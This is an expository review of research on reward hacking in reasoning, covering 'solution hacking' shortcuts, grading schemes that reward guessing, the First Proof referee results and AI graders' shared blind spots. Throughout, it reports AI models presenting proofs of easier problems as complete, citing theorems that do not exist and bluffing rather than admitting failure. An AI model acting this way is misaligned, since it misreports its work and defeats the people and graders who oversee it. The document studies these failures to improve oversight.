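In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human ratings with an automatic check of the final answer. Persuasiveness then has no effect on the reward, which removes the incentive that Wen and colleagues studied. Wen et al. (2026; a different Wen) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers also encouraged correct reasoning from early in training.

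The usual explanation is that bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found this true on a standard set of mathematics problems, which have many possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely. But when models had to choose the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, they often chose correctly for bad reasons.

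A faulty procedure can earn reward without a lucky guess. If all the training questions about leap years concern the years 1901 to 2099, the "divisible by 4" rule always gives the right answer, so even a perfectly accurate check of the final answer will reward it.

Correct answers often come with some faulty reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) split 1,000 solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B, into steps and had each step judged separately. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, yet a single reward for the whole solution would reinforce them along with the rest. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and such a reward would penalise them.

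Many wrong steps are harmless, though. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 pieces of reasoning that contained an error but reached the correct answer. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two cases.

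Even so, the written reasoning may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Based on their measurements, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that rewarding final answers does not guarantee that a model's reasoning has an important effect on its answer, or that a verifier can derive a clear answer from that reasoning.

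### Right answers by shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the essential step and does not establish the answer. Examples include generalising from a few cases, recalling a formula that the problem asks the model to derive, and silently dropping a condition to solve a simpler problem. The last kind, in which the simpler problem happens to have the right answer, was fairly uncommon. The miscellaneous category that contains it made up 18.7% of the shortcuts in physics, 14.5% in chemistry and 6.7% in mathematics.

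Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. A panel of AI judges found them in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Among answers marked correct, the share that relied on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older model. The share was about 21% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

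These percentages are uncertain for two reasons. One is that the definition seems to include some sound solutions. In one problem from the study, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right, even though the model avoided the number theory the examiners wanted.

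The other reason is the panel's accuracy. Compared with human experts, it missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported. That was in a sample where experts considered 35% of the solutions to be hacks, but with the same error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%. At those rates, a reported 21% would correspond to a true rate of about 9%. The panel evidently raises fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so it is unclear how to correct the figures for other problems.

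The study also tested finished models, so it can't show that training on final answers causes the shortcuts. Its comparison of successive versions is, if anything, evidence against this. The rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, but rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

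Ren and colleagues then told three of the models to avoid shortcuts, and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, up from none. Their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore come from answers that the panel judged to contain shortcuts. Without these instructions, the models had no incentive to decline a problem.

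### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how grading can reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an answer's expected score equals its probability of being right. "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of success. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their main concern is invented facts, but the argument also applies to partial solutions, since a model that has satisfied two conditions and can't satisfy the third loses no points by submitting its answer.

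Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

This works as intended only if the grader recognises wrong answers. Suppose it accepts a certain kind of wrong answer with probability q. An answer of that kind has an expected score of

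q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive whenever q is greater than t. The subtle errors in the opening example had an 80% chance of acceptance, so they would still pay at a threshold of 50%, though not at 90%. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that graders which are language models may sometimes accept a bluff. A penalty also does little about a substituted problem if the model is confident in its answer, because it has no reason to hold back.

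### Telling the model how good its grader is

Another approach is to change how the model learns from feedback. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduces reward hacking when the feedback comes from AI models. Harris and colleagues keep the flawed grader but tell the model about the grader's flaws. In their method, evaluation-conditioned training, developers attach a description of the grader to each training example. The model can then learn that certain answers score well with certain graders, rather than that those answers are always good. When the model is in use, developers attach a description of a better grader than any used in training, hoping the model will adjust its answers to suit that grader.

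Harris and colleagues tested the idea on two small tasks. In the first, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses to political questions, written from four perspectives that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the perspective, and the test prompts used the label "unbiased". An AI grader rated 64.8% of the resulting model's responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with randomly shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader and the model that wrote the training responses were both Claude models, which may have affected the scores.

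The second task tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. It earned one point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the grader was swayed. Labels gave the value of s during training, and in the final test the label described a grader that couldn't be swayed at all. The model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

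The model had to generalize less than this result may suggest. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it, so training had rewarded honesty and the model only had to extend the pattern to a stricter grader. The developers also knew exactly how the grader was flawed, and one-digit sums are easy for a model of this size. When a model substitutes a simpler problem, developers may not know that their grader accepts the substitute, and then they can't describe the flaw in a label. The model may also be unable to give a better answer, however strict a grader the label describes.

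## What human graders miss

People who can't check every step of a long answer look for signs that it is sound, such as fluent writing, a familiar method, correct routine steps and a plausible result. An answer that correctly solves a simpler problem than the one asked can show all of these signs.

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research mathematics, using problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published, so that a model can't look them up. In February 2026 it set ten questions and tried them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Question 2 asks whether there is a single function W that has a certain property for every object in a large family. Some answers instead chose a different W for each object, which is an easier problem with a well-known solution, according to Paul Nelson,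 who set the question.

An answer of this kind uses the right technical vocabulary. Its method is familiar because mathematicians have already written about the easier problem. Its calculations can all be correct, because each W works for its own object. Its conclusion is also correct, because a single W that works for every object exists. A reader could check every line without finding a mistake, and would see the fault only by comparing what the proof establishes with what the question asked. Sometimes, but not always, the model noted that it had solved a weaker problem, which makes the grader's job easy.

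The error was harder to spot in Question 3, which asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out any process whose rules use the polynomials that define that distribution. The models' best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can produce any distribution but sets its rules using the distribution itself. Some answers replaced the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula, so a reader who only looked for the polynomials by name would have missed the violation. Other answers switched to a related set of polynomials, for which a published paper had already solved the problem.

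Fluency misleads people partly because a person who uses the language of a specialised field correctly has normally studied that field. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid describes the reaction to some AI errors: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" The article adds that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

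### OpenAI's answers to the first batch

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of them had a high chance of being correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five. OpenAI had changed its mind about question 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The post does not explain what was wrong, so the error may not have been the one Nelson saw in the organisers' own tests.

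For some problems, OpenAI's staff had already chosen the best of several attempts, and they sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify a proof after experts had commented on it. Choosing the best attempt works like the filter in the previous section, so any wrong answer that passes is likely to be convincing.

Other people's submissions were also hard to judge. Howlett reports that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers released their own. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Google's Aletheia appeared to solve six of the ten problems, but experts disagreed about one of them.

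### Gaps at the hardest steps

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, with one solution missing because a system failed for technical reasons. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Solutions that needed at most minor revisions passed, and 17 of the 39 passed.

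In their reports, the referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it. This pattern makes random spot checks ineffective. If one vague paragraph takes up 2% of a proof, a reader who checks ten passages at random has about an 82% chance of missing it, but a reader who starts with the hardest step needs only one check.

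Problem 5 shows how much correct work can surround such a gap. The question was whether a particular random process has at most one invariant measure, meaning a distribution that stays the same once the process has reached it. Three of the four solutions showed that there is at least one, which mathematicians already knew. Two of these stated that they had not settled the actual question. The third, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, was presented as a complete proof. At the crucial point it treated a theorem as holding everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The solution's conclusion was still correct. All three referees rejected the proof, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

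On Problem 3, two systems reduced the question to a pair of lemmas and credited both to papers that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one system's lemma. One of the other system's lemmas was slightly stronger than an unproved conjecture. The rest of that system's argument was straightforward and apparently correct, so a reader who trusted the citations would have had little reason to object.

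The usual signs of quality can also count against good answers. The referees found one solution to Problem 8 generally lucid but rejected it because the most important step was missing. A referee thought one solution to Problem 7 was the worst written of the four, but its arguments were correct. The best solution to Problem 5 took a different approach from the human one, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. Skipping over an argument doesn't always hide an error either. All four solutions to Problem 7 explained standard facts at length and left out some less standard arguments, and all four passed.

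A grader may also have to decide how much of a question an answer must settle. Problem 3 asked for every value of a probability p at which a certain inequality holds. The human solution established a new result only for p up to 10^−46. A solution from ProofCouncil, a system led by researchers at ETH Zurich, proved the inequality for particular values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it can fail for most values above 1/3. All three referees passed this solution. A proof of special cases was a reasonable answer here because the general problem is still open.

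### How often the referees disagreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces all 100 of the referees' recommendations. The referees all gave the same rating to 30 of the 39 solutions. They gave different ratings to eight others but agreed on whether each should pass. They disagreed about whether a solution should pass only once, on the badly written solution to Problem 7. Abouzaid and colleagues' summaries describe two of these nine disagreements as unanimous. Of the 83 pairs of referees who reviewed the same solution, 81 agreed on whether it should pass.

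The referees agreed much less about what was wrong. In nine of the 17 passing solutions, at least one referee reported a mathematical error or gap. In eight of those nine, another referee reported none. Only about half of the 24 reports on the nine solutions mentioned a mathematical fault.

Some of these faults may not have been real. One referee found a step in a solution to Problem 2 unclear, but it turned out to follow immediately from a textbook formula. The others were minor by definition, since the solutions passed. Even so, two experts who both recommend acceptance may have noticed different things, and their agreement does not show that both checked the hardest step. The verdicts were also not fully independent, because the referees worked at the same meeting and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points.

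### Written rules and a second judge

Research problems are unusually hard to grade. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) covers easier problems on a much larger scale. Its 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs for mathematics contest problems, mostly at high-school level. Every judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The judges saw an official solution where one was available, marked each proof correct or incorrect, and gave a short written reason. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain.

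The instructions told judges to accept a proof that would earn at least five points out of seven. Such a proof could contain a small calculation error or overlook an easily handled special case. But judges had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obvious, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or relied on an obscure or non-existent theorem. If a proof skipped a step as trivial, judges were to assume that the model did not know how to derive it, rather than give it the benefit of the doubt that a human expert who writes "clearly" usually gets.

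One proof by Grok 3 Mini shows why the rule about patterns matters. The problem concerned all acute triangles. The model considered an equilateral triangle, where the claim is easy to see, and then tried a few specific examples. It attributed small mismatches in the numbers to rounding errors and concluded that the claim held for all acute triangles.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then they agree with probability

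(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%. This treats wrongly accepting a proof and wrongly rejecting one as equally likely. However, Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Suppose instead that overlooking errors is the only mistake judges make. About 57% of the proofs were incorrect, so if a judge misses the error in an incorrect proof with probability m, then

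0.57 · 2m(1 − m) = 0.096,

and m ≈ 9%. By this estimate, a single judge would falsely accept about one incorrect proof in eleven.

Even 9% could be too low, because that estimate still assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. If a proof of a special case convinces both judges, they agree, so the error doesn't lower the agreement rate. Such correlated errors are to be expected when answers look right to everybody for the same reasons.

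After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them AI-written summaries. For each proof, OpenAI's o4-mini described the argument and listed up to four possible faults, without giving a verdict. One type of fault on its list was proving specific cases and then claiming the general result. The judges reported that the summaries made them much faster and better at finding errors, but Dekoninck and colleagues did not measure this. They did check whether the summaries biased the judges towards o4-mini's assessments, and found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts matched the model's own. That is reassuring about bias, but it is also a reason to doubt that the summaries helped much, because agreement should have risen if they had often alerted judges to errors that o4-mini detected and the judges would have missed.

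The models in the corpus also sometimes reached the right answer without a valid proof. On a set of problems with a definite final answer, requiring both lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Judges seldom had a warning that a model had failed, since more than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained only 114 admissions that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those admissions came from o3.

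Neither First Proof nor the Open Proof Corpus separates substituted problems from other errors, so neither shows whether people miss them more often. Both also use human verdicts as the standard of correctness, so they cannot count errors that everyone missed. Wen and colleagues could measure how often their judges accepted wrong answers because they had full sets of tests to check the verdicts against, but they did not separate out substituted problems either.

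### How experts find the missing step

Experts with enough time and knowledge catch many of these errors. In First Proof's second batch, all three referees rejected a solution to Problem 4 that proved a weaker theorem than the one posed. All three also noticed that another solution cited a paper for a theorem that was essentially the problem itself, and that the paper contained no such theorem. The referees of Problem 10 rejected a solution that used an invented definition of the property in question, which made its argument irrelevant to the problem.

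The comments on the first batch explain how the mathematicians who had set the questions found such errors. Several knew that a proof must be wrong before they knew where the error was. Question 4, for example, is about an inequality for polynomials with only real roots. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so a valid proof has to use the fact that the operation involved keeps the roots real. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof never used that fact. On question 7, the AI proofs relied on only two properties. Shmuel Weinberger knew of a construction that had both properties but for which the proofs' conclusion was false, so no proof based on those two properties alone could succeed.

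In other cases, the expert first identified the hard part and then checked how the model had handled it. On question 8, the models adjusted a surface separately near each corner and each edge, but did not discuss whether the adjustments were compatible. Abouzaid concluded that there had to be a gap, and found it after a careful reading. In the best attempt at question 2, the model chose a suitable W, but its plan needed a certain expression to be constant. Nelson considered the simplest case, where the expression usually varies, so the plan could not work. He then looked for the first claim that was too strong and traced the error to a result the model had called standard.

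These mathematicians had a great advantage because they had already solved the problems. The second-batch referees were also specialists, and could evidently consult the human solutions, since some of their reports refer to those solutions. One referee of Problem 2 was apparently Richard Schwartz, who had posed it. An overseer using AI to solve a new problem has no such reference, but can still use part of the method by listing the conditions in the question and looking for where the proof uses each one. An unused condition shows where to look for an error, but doesn't prove there is one, since some theorems hold under weaker conditions than those stated.

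### Penalties for wrong answers

Expert review also takes a lot of time and effort. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the second-batch referees spent two intensive days on a kind of review that usually takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task."

First Proof (2026) announced in October that it had introduced negative scores for the third batch, to encourage systems to withhold wrong answers so that fewer reached the referees. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymised solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that correctness was scored from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a withheld answer scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one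 loses 1, then by Kalai and colleagues' formula a system should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

| System | Main model | Answers submitted | Answers counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

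Only Siege, which Anthropic provided, withheld any answers. The other four systems answered every problem despite the penalty, and half of their 40 answers didn't score high enough to count as correct. Ten of those 20 came from Humanize, the only system built on a model whose weights anyone can download. Siege submitted only two incorrect answers for the referees to catch, but its answers were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's (three of five were correct, compared with seven of ten). These samples are too small to show how well Siege judged its chances of being correct.

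In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the referees also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This makes it harder for good writing to make up for a missing step, or for bad writing to lower a valid proof's correctness score. Results for correctness and exposition differed substantially even for the best system, ProofCouncil, which solved nine of the ten problems but received negative average exposition scores on about a third of its solutions.

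## What AI graders miss, and why they share the error

Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers often prompt a general-purpose AI model to grade answers instead. The model can grade thousands of answers, but it may accept wrong ones for the same reasons people do, and it may be prone to the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

### How a model is told to grade

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had seven models grade more than 1,300 proofs that five AI models had written for 272 university-level problems. The prompt told each grader to act as a strict academic evaluator and to use only the rubric, which describes what a proof must contain to earn each of six scores from 0 to 1. The proof came next, and the grader had to reply with only a score, which it explained in a later message. The standard prompt had no separate place for the problem, so the grader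 had to infer the question from the rubric and whatever the proof restated.

Other prompts make the grader do more work or give it more help. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of AI graders, includes one prompt that asks which of two answers is better and another that makes the grader write its own reference answer first. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025; a different Ma) had AI graders score 435 AI-written proofs of contest problems from 0 to 7, giving them an official solution, a marking scheme, both or neither.

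Without the official solution or the marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 scored the proofs an average of 0.92 points higher than human experts did. With both, the difference almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1's scores were 2.58 points too high with neither, 2.45 too high with the official solution, and 0.42 too high with the marking scheme. The excess points went mainly to bad proofs. With neither aid, o3 gave 1.7 points too many to proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points.

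A typical user would probably see smaller gains than these. o3 had the same marking schemes as the human experts, and its scores moved further from theirs when Ma and colleagues gave it newly generated ones instead. Someone who asks a model to grade an answer to a new problem has no official solution or marking scheme.

### How often wrong proofs pass

In QEDBench, human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed best with the experts overall, but it still passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. In the Open Proof Corpus, which used easier problems, the estimate for a single human judge was about 9%.

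A grader's overall pass rate can hide its mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest to the experts' pass rate. But it accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed, and the two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out in the overall rate.

The largest score inflation was 0.36, by Llama 4 Maverick in combinatorics, compared with 0.106 for the same model across all subjects. In complex analysis, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because they took off marks for missing routine steps that the experts didn't require. Newer models have since replaced all seven graders, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of mistake they made.

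### Taking the question from the answer

A grader can fail by accepting the answer's version of the question. One QEDBench problem asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. Some models "proved" it by inventing algebraic facts. Human experts gave these proofs 0 or 0.25, but nearly every AI grader gave 0.9, which counts as a pass. The prompt, which instructed the graders to rely only on the rubric, may have contributed to this.

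Another problem, which also asked for a proof of a false statement, concerned minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total edge weight. The statement was that a network has exactly one such tree if and only if two properties hold. One solution gave a valid counterexample showing that the first property isn't necessary. DeepSeek-V3 gave the solution 0.75, below the pass mark, because the solution refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro also deducted points for this, but gave a passing 0.9.

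Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a case of graders penalising the truth. DeepSeek-V3 did object to the correct part of the solution, but it also praised the false theorem that had replaced the original, crediting the solution with showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having one tree. A human expert gave what appears to be the same solution only 0.25 because that claim is also false.

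Graders also overlooked an unused condition. In a graph-theory problem, a correct construction needs the graph to be connected. The human expert gave all five models 0.5 because their constructions never used this condition. A Claude model gave one of these solutions 0.9 and praised its structure.

The LLMBar-Neighbor test set isolates this kind of failure. Each item pairs an answer to the user's instruction with an answer to a closely related one, and the grader should prefer the first. But *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that some of the labels are wrong. In one item, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The answer labelled better is vague filler, while the other gives practical advice, which shows that an answer to a related question is sometimes good enough for the original.

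Making the grader write its own answer before it reads the model's should help, because it then has to interpret the question itself. But if it makes the same substitution as the model, its own answer will seem to confirm the mistake.

### Trusting sophisticated form

Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 the official solution and marking scheme and takes the median of five scores. They examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the five scores differed from the experts' by two or more points. ProofGrader gave too much credit about as often as too little. It gave too much when a proof followed the structure of the marking scheme or used elaborate techniques, even if the proof's central claims were false. It gave too little when, for example, it counted one flaw twice or required a justification for every small step.

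ProofGrader also tended to treat fatal errors, such as a broken reduction, as minor gaps in justification. A reduction replaces a problem with an easier one whose solution would settle the original. If the reduction is broken, the rest of the proof may correctly solve the easier problem without settling the original.

Legal examiners had a similar experience. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes AI models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The best attempt, by GPT-4.1, scored 37 out of 100 with the human examiners. An AI examiner put too much weight on style and length and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to passing.

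AI graders' scores are at most weakly correlated with how mathematical a proof looks. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used mathematical typesetting. The correlation between density and score was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no clear correlation. But it gave up to 0.5 to responses that contained only the restated problem and an error message, on the grounds that they included the right context and formatting.

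A correct final answer can also make bad reasoning look sound. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested whether AI models could find misconceptions in pupils' explanations of their work. For example, a pupil might calculate (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front because the question contains negative numbers. That gives −3, which is right, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

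Gemini 3 Flash found the misconception in 84% of 61 correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 57% for a much smaller model trained for the task. Such answers made up only 1.6% of all responses, however, so Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every real misconception it found. Two questions accounted for 71% of the cases because a common faulty rule happened to give the right answer for their numbers. The remedy is to choose numbers for which the faulty rule gives a wrong answer, just as a leap-year test should include years outside 1901 to 2099, when every fourth year is a leap year.

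Imran and Bulathwela found the same effect in AI-written solutions to competition problems. Gemini detected faulty reasoning in 93.5% of solutions with a wrong final answer, but in only 83% of those with a right one.

### Errors that leave nothing false on the page

Researchers who plant known errors can also count the ones that human experts would miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering or deleting passages, then asked AI systems to review the papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

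The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed from a paper the study's preregistration details and the statement that its authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors reported only the results that suited them.

Omissions are hard to spot because everything left in the paper may be true. A proof that drops a condition is hard to catch for the same reason, as with the answers to First Proof's Question 2 that used a different W for each object. But the grader of a proof can check it against the conditions stated in the question, whereas the systems in Litvak's test needed prior knowledge of what a psychology paper should contain.

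Litvak made the test hard on purpose because the systems had easily caught an earlier set of errors. The test also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were valid.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and also had AI systems review clean copies to check for false alarms. Skepthical, a system that combines models from three companies with software checks, had the highest detection rate in astrophysics, at 70.6%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest in machine learning, at 81.1%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on clean copies were clearly false. But among the leading systems' comments on mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in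 machine learning.

One group of errors had three levels: typos, mismatches between a paper's methods and its results, and contradictions between the abstract and the main text. Mismatches are the closest of these to a substituted problem, and systems caught them least often. In machine learning, the average detection rates were 45% for mismatches, 71% for typos and 81% for contradictions. The order was the same in astrophysics. These rates are rough because each level had only 15 errors per field.

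Claude Opus 4.7 caught more of the astrophysics errors when the prompt told it what to look for. It caught 36.7% with a one-sentence prompt and 52.5% with a 471-word prompt that described four kinds of error. A prompt of almost 6,000 words raised this only to 53.3%. The share of its comments on clean papers that were false rose from 1.0% with the shortest prompt to 19.3% with the medium one, then fell to 5.2% with the longest. A prompt that asks specifically about dropped conditions might therefore catch more of them, though perhaps with more false alarms.

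### How much the grader checks

Graders miss some errors because they never check the material that would reveal them. In the astrophysics test, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it caught at most 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, caught 46.7%.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measured how looking up source figures affects error detection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short AI-written briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies. Some briefs contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check every figure. It caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

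Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. He told it that a lookup would take 3 minutes, that a missed error would waste 10 hours, and how often the briefs were wrong. The true error rate was 30%, and when the prompt gave that rate, the reviewer missed no errors. When the prompt gave 3% instead, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 wrong figures.

The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, but it accepted a false error rate. At a 3% error rate, skipping the checks would lose an expected 18 minutes, while checking everything would take 27. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

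The experiment tested one model with explicit costs in its prompt, so other graders may behave differently. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so more checking would have fixed the errors. But when an answer solves a simpler problem than the one asked, more checking helps only if it includes rereading the question.

### When graders share a blind spot

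Adding a second grader helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each grader misses a share p of the errors, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, one grader's misses say nothing about the other's, and if r is 1, both miss exactly the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is

P(both miss) = p² + r · p(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If p is 0.3, both graders miss 9% of errors when r is 0 and 21.6% when r is 0.6. Dividing by p gives the share of the first grader's misses that the second one also misses:

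p + r(1 − p).

Suppose a model and its grader are each prone to a mistake on 30% of problems, and the grader accepts any mistake it would have made itself. The grader then accepts 30% of the model's wrong answers if their mistakes are uncorrelated, but 72% if the correlation is 0.6.

Models that grade their own work are an obvious place to look for shared weaknesses. Ma and colleagues compared three models as graders of proofs written by those same models, and gave the graders the official solution and marking scheme. The table shows how far each grader's average score was above or below the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 7.

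| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Each grader's scores were least accurate on its own model's proofs. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 scored their own proofs too high, while o3 scored its own too low. But o3 was a strict grader in general, and all three were fairly generous to Gemini's proofs. After subtracting the average for each grader and for each set of proofs, all three favoured their own work, by 0.18 points for o3, 0.36 for Gemini and 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1.

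Gonzalez and colleagues also found little favouritism. After they adjusted for proof quality, the effect of grading a model from the same family ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale. The top of that range equals 0.23 points out of 7, so the two studies agree fairly well.

Using a grader from another company therefore removes only a small bias, and the new grader may still miss the same errors. The graders in QEDBench came from seven model families, and nearly all of them accepted proofs of the false algebra statement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. It reports that AI graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, r will rise as p falls, and a second grader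 will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

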